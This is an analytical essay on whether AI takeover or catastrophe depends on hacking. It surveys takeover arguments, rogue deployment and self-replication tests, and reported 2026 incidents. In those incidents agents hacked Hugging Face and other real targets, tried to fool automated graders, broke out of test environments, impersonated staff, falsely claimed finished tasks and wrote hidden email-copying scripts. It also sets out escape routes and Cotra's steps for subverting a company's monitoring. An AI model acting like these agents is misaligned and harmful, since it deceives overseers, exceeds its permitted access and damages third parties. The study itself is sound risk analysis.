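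A far more powerful AI might have a 99% chance of success with hacking and 95% without it. Both are well above 63%, so it would make the attempt either way. According to Carlsmith, much of the classic literature concerns a superintelligent AI like this, which could take over the world very easily and by many methods. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failure, and it can avoid methods it dislikes because plenty of others remain.

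The classic argument therefore depends very little on hacking, but it assumes that the AI has an enormous advantage over the rest of civilisation. Carlsmith finds it "worryingly plausible" that a superintelligent AI might gain such an advantage, though he thinks people may well be able to prevent this. A weaker AI may have only a few methods, and hacking may be the best of them. If it couldn't hack and its other methods all involved deceiving people, training it to dislike deception might be enough to stop it, whereas a superintelligence might find a way around that dislike.

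*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) supports the classic view with a comparison to chess. It is safe to predict that a superhuman chess program will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its exact moves. Similarly, nobody can predict exactly what a misaligned superintelligence would do, but if the comparison holds, it would find a substitute for hacking, so there is no need to list them all. However, a very strong chess player can give up a rook and still beat a beginner, but would probably lose to a near equal. In the same way, whether an AI could do without hacking depends on how far ahead of its opponents it is.

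### Large numbers of human-level systems

Another argument for existential risk is that a large enough population of AI systems with ordinary human skills might be able to overpower humanity, even without anything like Bostrom's superpowers.

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely arrives around 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year, on one set of assumptions about how much computing power it needs. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent or buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so their numbers might reach billions.

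The argument concerns whether the AI systems would succeed in disempowering humanity if they wanted to and worked together. Humans could switch off the computers the systems run on, so the systems would need somewhere safe to run. They could recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or exploit security flaws in their own company's servers to use the machines for something else while appearing to do their assigned work. From a safe base, they could manufacture military equipment, develop biological weapons, or break into computers around the world to disable other people's equipment. At each stage, at least one option involves no hacking.

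This doesn't quite settle what would happen without hacking, because ordinary human skills include hacking. Hundreds of millions of AI systems that could each do any remote job would all be competent hackers unless somebody had removed that ability. Without it, they would still have the advantage of numbers and wealth, which is the core of the argument. But they would depend more on human helpers, whom police could find and arrest. Governments could also shut the systems down more easily if they ran in a few large data centres and had no secret copies elsewhere. The argument still holds without hacking, but the systems would be more vulnerable while they still needed protection from being switched off.

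Carlsmith similarly thinks humanity's position would be tenuous in a world with many AI systems if nearly all of the most capable ones were seeking power in unintended ways and such systems drove most scientific, technological and economic growth. They could have gained their place in the economy by doing useful work.

### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that the usual story of AI takeover, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and conquers the world, is only one possibility. People worry about superintelligence because they assume it would include whatever abilities are needed to take over the world. An AI with only those abilities, which Sotala calls crucial capabilities, would be just as worrying, even if it were mediocre at everything else. His main examples are cyberwarfare, biological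 warfare and social manipulation, and he expects there are others.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly holds that various advanced capabilities could be enough to pose an existential risk, and that an AI needn't reach human level overall to be dangerous.

The hacking skill an AI needs to be dangerous depends on the world's defences and on the outcome in question. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let an AI dominate the world completely. Sotala adds "major strategic advantage", which need only be large enough to let it cause a catastrophe. An AI might hack well enough to gain a major advantage but not a decisive one. Sotala warns that a catastrophe caused by such an AI could still disrupt institutions and make long-term planning harder, and people might then fail to stop a later AI from doing something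 worse.

Sotala's scenarios are disjunctive, meaning they have the form "A or B or C". If any one of several capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, no single one is necessary. But an AI needs both a source of power and enough freedom to use it, so hacking is unnecessary only if the AI can get both in other ways. Sotala's options can be sorted as follows.

| What the AI needs | Options that involve hacking | Options that need not involve hacking |
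|---|---|---|
| A source of power | Cyberwarfare | Biological warfare, social manipulation, a gradual shift of power to AI |
| Freedom to act | Escape through a technical weakness | Escape by manipulating people, voluntary release, control in practice despite official confinement |

Removing the middle column still leaves at least one option in each row. For example, a company might release an AI because of commercial pressure, and the AI might then use a biological weapon. Sotala also observes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence.

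A long list of options can be misleading, though, because some of them may be very unlikely. Hacking could then account for most of the risk without being necessary.

Hacking might have an unusually large effect because each successful break-in can provide computing power and access that help with the next one. An AI above some level of skill might therefore spread from a few machines to a large share of the world's computers, while a slightly weaker one would soon fail. This could make hacking a crucial capability by itself, but biological weapons have a similar threshold. A contagious disease spreads widely only if each infected person infects more than one other person on average, so a small improvement in a biological weapon could make an equally large difference.

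A route to catastrophe can begin without hacking but involve it later. In one of Sotala's example scenarios, Google follows the strategic advice of an AI and becomes too powerful for society to stop. The AI starts with authorised access and never has to escape, but the code it writes secretly sabotages other organisations' AI projects. This is hacking if the code runs on their computers without permission. Without hacking, the route would need a substitute at this late stage. Google might, for instance, buy its competitors or hire away their researchers.

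In the other scenario, many fairly weak AI systems attack humanity early because each thinks a more capable rival might otherwise act first. They expect that they will probably fail, but that waiting would give them even less chance of achieving their goals. Some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Hacking probably matters more here than in a takeover by a superintelligence, because these systems have neither the time to build legitimate influence nor the ability to invent alternatives.

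### Lists of dangerous capabilities

Reviews of AI risk often list the abilities that could help an AI escape human control. In its table of these abilities, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes "offensive cyber capabilities", defined as the ability to develop and use cyberweapons or other means of attack. The table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* omits them, but both tables are only selections, so the change doesn't mean the writers decided hacking was unimportant.

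Even if both tables were complete, they would not show that hacking was necessary. The 2025 report describes the abilities as dangerous "in certain combinations", and the 2026 report says an AI would probably need a range of them. But as in Mackie's account of causes, each ability in such a combination may still be replaceable.

An ability may also involve hacking even if its name doesn't include "cyber". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication, a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself, into exfiltration and adaptation. Exfiltration means getting a copy out of the developer's computers, which an AI might do by hacking or by misusing a network connection it has permission to use.

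The same paper does describe autonomy as necessary for loss of control. This claim is easier to defend than a similar one about hacking, because hacking is only one of the things an autonomous AI might do. An AI that can't act without step-by-step human direction can't hack, recruit helpers or run a company on its own initiative.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives hacking a secondary role. It suggests that loss of control could arise from advances in deception or persuasion, or from combined expertise in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, which might allow an AI to improve itself repeatedly. In the second case, hacking skill comes with the technical knowledge that makes an AI good at building other AI systems, so developers may find it hard to build an automated AI researcher that can't hack.

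### What surveys of researchers reveal

Researchers' views are some evidence about whether an AI catastrophe would require hacking. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of various scenarios. None of the scenario descriptions mentions hacking, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

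| Scenario | Would an AI have to hack? |
|---|---|
| A single superintelligent AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Not necessarily |
| Many AI systems seek influence, then turn on humanity or fail catastrophically | Not necessarily |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and humans lose influence over the future | No |
| Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans | No |
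| People deliberately misuse AI | Only for some kinds of misuse |

The median estimates for the five scenarios ranged from 10% to 12.5%. The "other scenarios" option had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the alternatives respondents described had never been made public. Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

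These results suggest that researchers didn't agree on a single story in which an AI hacks its way to power. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control, leaving the rest for war, misuse and other causes. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario, though perhaps only because they had come to expect another catastrophe first. But the survey can't show how many respondents thought hacking was necessary within a scenario, since someone who considered a superintelligent takeover likely might have imagined it with or without hacking.

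Newer surveys have the same limitation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports median estimates of 5% or 10% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, depending on the wording of the question. One version asked about outcomes caused by a failure to control advanced AI, and the others about outcomes caused by future AI advances in general. None of the versions specified how an AI would cause these outcomes.

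*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that data are still lacking on which arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible. It also finds that many AI experts know little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas are the least concerned about catastrophe. Some experts may therefore have no settled view on whether an AI would need to hack. A survey could find out what the others think by asking them for the probability of a catastrophe twice, the second time assuming that no AI could ever gain unauthorised access to a computer.

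## Getting beyond the developer's control, and staying there

Most takeover stories begin with copies of an AI running where nobody supervises them, obtaining money and computers, and keeping people from shutting them down. Hacking could help with each of these steps, so an AI that couldn't hack would need another way to do each one.

A rogue deployment is a set of copies of an AI running without the knowledge or control of the people responsible for it. The copies may run on outside computers or inside the developer's own data centres. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, set out a threat model called "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control obtain computers, make more copies of themselves and evade shutdown. The threat model describes how this could happen and isn't evidence that it has happened.

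### Leaving the developer's computers

If a developer keeps a model's weights secret, the model normally runs on guarded servers. To escape by hacking, it would have to get past the restrictions on its environment, reach the weights, send out a very large file unnoticed and start running on another machine. A failure at any step could alert the developer.

Some models don't need to escape because their developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model outside the developer's control. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post from the AI developer Anthropic, note that an AI spreading between computers could download its weights again from a public site instead of carrying them. But publishing the weights doesn't by itself create a rogue deployment, because whoever downloads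 the model controls it until they set it free or lose track of it. The most capable models are usually closed, meaning their weights aren't published, so preventing them from hacking would still block one means of escape.

People could also steal the weights. Better computer security would help against outside hackers, but a dishonest employee might copy files they are allowed to open. Thieves would presumably want to control the AI, but they might know less than the developer about how to supervise it.

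An AI might instead recruit an accomplice by persuasion, payment or blackmail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees can copy the weights and that each has an independent 1% chance of agreeing to do so. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

If the developer's systems release the weights only when two employees act together, the AI needs at least two to agree, and the chance falls to 26%. Both figures assume that the AI can approach everyone without anybody reporting it, an assumption that favors the AI.

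The owners might also free the AI themselves, and Sotala gives five reasons. They could hope to profit from its independence, or fear losing to a competitor that had already freed its own. Criminals or terrorists could release an AI to do damage. Some owners might object to confining it on ethical or philosophical grounds. Others might think it safe because it seems too weak to do harm or seems to have good values. Someone in desperate circumstances, such as a person close to death, might decide they had little to lose.

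Commercial pressure is probably the most common of these reasons, since an agent that must ask permission for everything saves its owner less work. Confidence in an AI's safety may be the most dangerous, because a misaligned AI could earn that confidence by behaving well until its owners released it.

An AI can gain power while still officially confined, like the strategic adviser in Sotala's Google scenario. If its advice has never been wrong, employees may not want to risk their jobs by going against it, although the AI still depends on what they are willing to do.

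Some people may set an AI loose on purpose. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the term "sovereign agents" for AI agents that pursue their own survival indefinitely and independently of human oversight. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian account of his November 2026 report, he describes three ways in which one could arise:

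- Someone tells the agent to survive.
- Someone gives it a task so long or difficult that it never ends.
- The agent concludes that continuing to exist is the best way to complete its task.

None of these requires hacking. Hayum cites Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could obtain the resources it needed, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. He thinks AI agents had limited abilities at that time, but says they have improved considerably since.

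An AI needs hacking to escape supervision only if its weights are secret, the people with access to them are honest and careful, and its owners are determined to keep it confined. A company with good security might meet all three conditions for years, but every company with a dangerous model would have to meet them for hacking to be necessary in general.

### Finding money and computers

An AI that has left its developer's computers still needs hardware to run on. It could hack into other people's machines, or rent machines with money it stole by hacking. It could also rent them without any hacking, if it earned the money, got it by fraud or found a human helper willing to pay.

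A population of AI copies can support itself through paid work only if each copy earns, on average, at least as much as its computer costs. Suppose a copy rents its computer for $2 an hour. If it earns $3 an hour, every two copies can pay for a third, and the population grows. If it earns $1.50, four copies can pay for only three computers, and the population shrinks. Copies on hijacked machines don't need to earn anything because they pay no rent, but their population shrinks unless they spread to new machines at least as fast as the owners clean up the old ones.

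Honest work might leave a rogue AI little surplus. If many companies sell the labour of equally capable AI systems, competition should push its price down towards the cost of computing, and a rogue copy would also have to pay to stay hidden. Fraud doesn't have this limit, because the proceeds depend on how much the victims can lose. An AI that couldn't hack might therefore rely mainly on fraud. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the Anthropic researchers as saying that replication could take the form of a model that breaches data centres, or one that "scams people for compute credits".

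Rented computers are easier to take away from an AI than hijacked ones, because a cloud provider can check who its customers are and close suspicious accounts. An AI could spread its copies across many providers under false names, or rent through people who sympathise with it or don't know what the computers are for, but each extra account would make it more likely that someone noticed. Thousands of hijacked devices in private homes have no common supplier who could cut them all off. Hacking may therefore help an AI more with keeping hardware than with getting it.

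### Tests of self-replication

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how close AI models are to copying themselves across the internet. It uses a modified form of fault tree analysis to divide replication into four capabilities, and tests them with 20 groups of tasks. Researchers ran the tasks in closed environments and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment companies. The right-hand column below is an inference from AISI's descriptions.

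| Capability | Example of a task | Does the step need hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Usually, unless the weights are public or a person hands them over |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud computing account; pass an identity check | No |
| Replicating onto computers | Start a working copy that can then make further copies | Not on rented machines |
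| Persistence | Set up a system for directing many machines | Not on rented machines |

The best of the seven leading models AISI tested scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. These are "pass@10" scores, which count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. That is a lenient standard for an escape, because a failed attempt might alert the developer. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a pass@10 score of 50% means a single attempt works only about 7% of the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 50%).

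The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at the identity check, which required a fake identity card and a matching photograph. They also struggled to copy weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

Of these three weaknesses, only the failure to get past the defences around the weights is clearly a failure at hacking, so better hacking alone would not have been enough for these models to replicate. AISI expected later models to do much better at the identity check because image generation had improved since the tests.

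AISI argues that a model that fails any of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes them all would succeed. The first claim is weaker if a model can get around a task it fails. AISI says the identity check would be a significant barrier to ordinary financial services "without human enablers". An accomplice with a bank account could remove that barrier, and an AI that used only cryptocurrency might never face it. The scores may also understate what the models could do, because some noticed they were in a simulation and refused to go on, while others claimed to have finished tasks they had not started.

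More recent tests have measured whether models can complete the whole process. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in one test, the success rate rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

Zhou and Freeman tested a slower kind of replication that doesn't depend on data centres, in which small models spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got an AI running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The researchers also got 15 cheap TV boxes to run a relatively large model together, though slowly. These results partly answer the doubt that the ordinary hijacked computers in Ord's botnet scenario would be too weak to run an advanced AI.

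Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Small error rates add up over a long process, so a model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time will get through all ten only 35% of the time. GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, completed the process, but The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security measures from the test. Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, they expect the number of copies to take days to double.

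Security experts disagree about how much this matters. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, considers the scenario reasonable to think about but says nobody yet knows how likely it is. The experiments provide stronger evidence that a small model could use hijacked devices than that it could capture enough of them on the real internet, where owners and security companies would respond.

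Each device in this scenario belongs to somebody else, so the AI would have to hack each one to spread. Preventing AI systems from hacking would stop this kind of replication, but would do little to stop copies that pay for their servers. The results therefore suggest that hacking is more useful to an escaped AI than it seemed, but they don't show that the AI would need to hack.

### The incidents of 2026

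In 2026, several AI systems hacked real targets without being told to. The largest known case is the July attack on Hugging Face. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, each with its own permitted target. About a third of the exercises were accidentally made impossible to complete. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one, but caused no major damage.

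The agents had already found a way to get the answers to their exercises. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that the agents expected an automated marker to check how they had got the answers, although it never did, and that most of the attackers were looking for information that would help them fool it.

Other organisations then reported their own incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies. It blamed a mistake in how an outside evaluator had set up the tests. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of the 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, or about 8%. The figures aren't comparable, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action in a single evaluation, while Anthropic counted intrusions across a much larger and more varied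 set of runs.

All these agents were taking part in tests of hacking ability, which might have made them unusually likely to hack. That is a weaker explanation for an incident in October 2026. The research company Trajectory Labs told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents then probed the real website of Epoch AI, the organisation responsible for the mathematics test, for administrators' credentials and private records. Some posed as Epoch AI's staff. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to hack or impersonate anyone, and they apparently did both when ordinary methods failed.

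These incidents are good evidence that AI agents will sometimes hack, unasked, as a means to a narrow goal, but much weaker evidence that the agents wanted power. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* argues that an agent that expects someone to grade its work may hide a shortcut just to improve its score, without malice or a wish to rebel. Some of the agents in July even refused to take part in what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking".

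Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who say they have no special knowledge of AI see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but add that software doesn't have to be autonomous to do terrible damage. A break-in can do the same harm whether the agent behind it is after power or a test score. The agent's motive matters more to what it does afterwards, such as whether it tries to keep its access.

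There is also no public evidence that the agents gained lasting independence. Most of those attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and the company locked out the rest the next day. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of activity. By October 2026, AI systems had done two of them, breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of their own test environments. The other two, full escape and infiltration of an organisation from the inside, were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

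The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses stronger language, saying that "significant loss of control events" are already happening (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*). This is a fair description if loss of control means that people temporarily can't direct or stop an AI. But the July attack did not meet the stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

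### Takeover through the AI company itself

An AI might not have to leave its developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment there, based on what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to remove. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

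This assessment is unusually well informed, because the four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information. But the companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR saying so. METR also admits that its need for good relations with them affected some of its decisions, such as which redactions to challenge.

In July, shortly before OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI or copied their own weights outside the company, though he doubts they did.

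Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped to investigate the July attack, argued in August 2026 that a takeover could begin in this way. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing its seriousness with the cheating by single agents that developers had reported six months earlier, so the figure isn't a probability. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

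1. Agents set up a hidden and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. They bring newer, more capable models into the group and try to make those models serve its interests.
3. They compromise the company's security and monitoring, which makes the deployment harder to find.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, until the group controls its operations and the development of future AI.
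5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's systems, and the group uses this to seize power.

Cotra thought that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She gave no such date for a takeover.

The steps differ in how much they depend on hacking. Cotra doesn't classify them in this way, so the table below is an inference.

| Step | Would the agents need to hack? |
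|---|---|
| Starting a hidden deployment | Probably, unless their work already allows them to start copies that nobody checks |
| Bringing in newer models | Not if they help to train those models or can persuade them to join |
| Weakening security and monitoring | Yes, unless the company has put them in charge of these systems |
| Controlling the company | No, if the company hands over the work |
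| Seizing power | Not through systems that governments have already let them run |

Hacking matters most at the beginning, when people still watch the agents and limit what they can do. Each time a company gives its agents more authority, they have less to break into. For example, an agent that maintains the monitoring software can ignore a hidden copy of an agent without hacking anything. Better internal security would therefore do less and less to prevent this kind of takeover, unless the company kept agents from controlling the software that monitors them.

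Hacking also affects how many of the company's AI systems must be misaligned at the start. In Cotra's account, the problem could begin with one group of agents that gains more access by breaking into other systems. Without hacking, those agents would have only the access the company had given them. They could wait for more, but would have to hide their aims for longer and hope the company didn't replace them first. If nearly all of the company's agents were misaligned, together they might already have all the access they needed.

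An agent with authorised access can be dangerous even during an ordinary task. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI isn't sure why it wrote them. If the agent already had permission to handle the email, it could have leaked the messages without hacking.

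The main sceptical reply is that the July attack doesn't establish Cotra's chain of events. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, made this objection to a similar argument before Cotra published hers. The agents were taking part in a single hacking evaluation, for which OpenAI had reduced or switched off several safeguards. The reader accepts that the attack showed an extreme pursuit of a goal, but says it did not show that the agents had a goal that would last beyond the evaluation, or a "durable drive for power". On this view, the path from seeking a high score to taking over the world is a coherent threat model with little evidence behind it.

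The objection about safeguards is only partly convincing. Normal safeguards would probably have prevented some of what happened in July, but agents can start hacking even when they haven't been given a hacking exercise. The same reader mentions an OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment during an ordinary programming task, just to publish its results somewhere it had no permission to post.

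The objection about goals is stronger. Some agents in July ended their own runs early to help the others, which suggests that they weren't each pursuing only their own score. But they were all working on the same evaluation, and agents that cooperate to cheat on a test may have no reason to keep cooperating once it ends. Cotra doesn't claim that these agents were trying to take over OpenAI. She expects that another jump of similar size in agents' cooperation, deceptiveness and ambition could lead them to try hard to maintain a hidden deployment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether future agents will have longer-lasting goals, which investigating the July agents can't settle.

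What the agents did with their access to OpenAI's cluster would be more direct evidence about the first step. But that was outside the scope of METR and Redwood Research's investigation, and by mid-September 2026 nobody independent of OpenAI had published an account of it.

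## Whether hacking alone could cause a catastrophe

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran code on dozens of servers, but nobody died. To kill ten million people by hacking, an AI would also have to reach computers that control physical equipment, use that equipment to do damage, and cause that many deaths before people could repair the damage. Hacking alone would be enough only if none of these steps required another special ability.

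| Step | What hacking can supply | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a computer | Nearly everything, if the computer has a flaw within the AI's reach | Enough secrecy to avoid early discovery |
| Control of equipment | Commands that look genuine | Equipment that obeys software; knowledge of how it works |
| Physical damage | Harmful commands | Machinery that can break or hurt people; operators and safety devices that fail to stop it |
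| Mass death | Attacks on many places at once | A weapon, or people who can't live without the damaged equipment |
| Failure to recover | Repeated attacks; loss of records and communications | Slow repairs; too little outside help |

An AI has to complete every step, and small chances of failure at each one add up, as they do in self-replication. Hacking is nearly sufficient only where the conditions in the right-hand column already hold, so the AI doesn't have to create them.

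### What AI systems can break into

The evidence of AI ability is strongest for the first step. AISI tests whether models can plan and carry out long attacks on their own in "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that contain vulnerabilities. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. The Decoder reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

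A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds 6 times could have a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the difference between 3 and 6 might be luck.

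A shorter range called "Cooling Tower" is more relevant to physical harm, because it simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April, though AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by how long the tasks take people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark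 the start of a faster trend.

These abilities soon spread beyond a few companies. In July 2026, AISI found in its cyber tests that an open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released it, as Epoch AI notes. This suggests that hacking ability at this level isn't enough to cause a catastrophe under present conditions, where most users don't want to cause one and developers try to block those who do. It is weak evidence about what such a model could do without safeguards if someone used it to try to cause a catastrophe.

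Even a perfect score on every range would be weak evidence that a model could cause physical harm. Designers deliberately put vulnerabilities in a range, and AISI says its results don't establish how well models would do against defended company networks. A model can also fail several times on a range without consequences, while a real power company might notice the first attempt and lock the intruder out. Most importantly, an attack on a range affects only software. "Cooling Tower" has no physical tower that can break, no engineer who might close a valve by hand, and no town that depends on the plant. The tests therefore measure access and some of the skill needed for control, but none of the later steps.

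### From commands to broken machines

Hackers have rarely destroyed machinery. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) counts only three cases: Stuxnet, a 2014 attack on a German steel mill, and a 2022 attack on a steelworks in Khuzestan, Iran.

Stuxnet is the best-known cyberattack to cause physical damage. The usual estimate is that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, put the number at a couple of hundred on the podcast ChinaTalk. Even on the higher estimate, the damage was limited to one site, and Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. Besides getting into the computers, Stuxnet's makers had to know how the centrifuges worked, what would wear them out, and how to keep the plant's staff from realising what was wrong.

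The Khuzestan attack also required detailed knowledge of an industrial process. The hackers caused a spill of molten steel, which started a fire. Bahrami and colleagues attribute the attack to Israel and say the hackers first used the plant's cameras to check that nobody was on the floor. An attacker who wanted to kill people would have skipped this check, but the victims would have been limited to workers at one plant.

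Attacks on power grids have affected more people, though only briefly. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for one to six hours. The 2016 attack that 80,000 Hours cites blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Hackers had opened circuit breakers, which engineers could close by hand. Saxe thinks this is typical because, although internet-connected systems control a lot of physical equipment, there is often a manual alternative.

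The most expensive attack, NotPetya, broke no machinery. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine in 2017, and it spread around the world, making computers unusable by scrambling their data. The US government estimated the cost at about $10 billion. Most of the cost came from lost business and replacing computers. The total is about 1% of the trillion dollars that Carlsmith gives as an example of the damage in his fourth premise.

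### The "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came

No one has carried out a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack over computer networks that does as much strategic damage as a military strike, although many security experts expected one in the early 2000s. Bahrami and colleagues think AI will change this, but they first present the sceptics' argument that cyberattacks have been very useful for spying and have sometimes helped an army, yet have never decided a conflict by themselves. When US forces entered Venezuela in January 2026, for example, a cyberattack briefly cut the power in Caracas, but the operation depended on special forces.

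Sceptics have several explanations for this record:

- A state can't threaten to use a particular hack without warning the victim to fix the flaw it exploits.
- A routine software update can break an attack that took months to prepare.
- Victims can copy the attacker's tools and use them in return.
- The effects are usually temporary. Hackers can't disarm an army or occupy territory.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer describes a "subversive trilemma". An attacker wants a hack to be fast, powerful, and controllable, but improving any one of these tends to make the others worse. For example, a fast and powerful attack may spread to the wrong targets, while a precise one takes a long time to prepare.

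Hackers may be able to do more damage than past attacks suggest, because states often hold back. Bahrami and colleagues describe a 2021 attack, again attributed to Israel, that disabled about 80% of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations. The attackers deliberately spared some stations and warned the emergency services. Two years later, hackers disabled about 70% of the stations and claimed they could have disabled them all. The second attack also shows that a victim may not fix its weaknesses even after a public humiliation.

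However, restraint is a poor explanation for the limited damage from Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine in 2022. Russia attacked communications and energy systems at the start of its invasion, when it had every reason to do as much damage as it could. Ukraine recovered quickly, and Russia later did far more harm to the power grid with missiles and drones. Russia is one of the world's most experienced cyber powers and had years to prepare and an army on the ground, but it could not cause a lasting national blackout by hacking.

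Bahrami and colleagues reply that most of these limits apply only to human hackers. A team of people can prepare only so many attacks at once and needs time to replace each one it uses. An AI system could look for new flaws constantly, keep several ways into each target open, and adapt when the target changes. A victim might restore its computers only to lose them again the next day. Such attacks could keep a power grid offline for weeks without damaging any equipment, and its customers would suffer as much as if it had been bombed.

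They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. A simple model shows how this would work. Suppose attackers disable a share *a* of the working systems each day, and engineers restore a share *r* of the broken ones. After a while, the share that is out of action settles at

a / (a + r).

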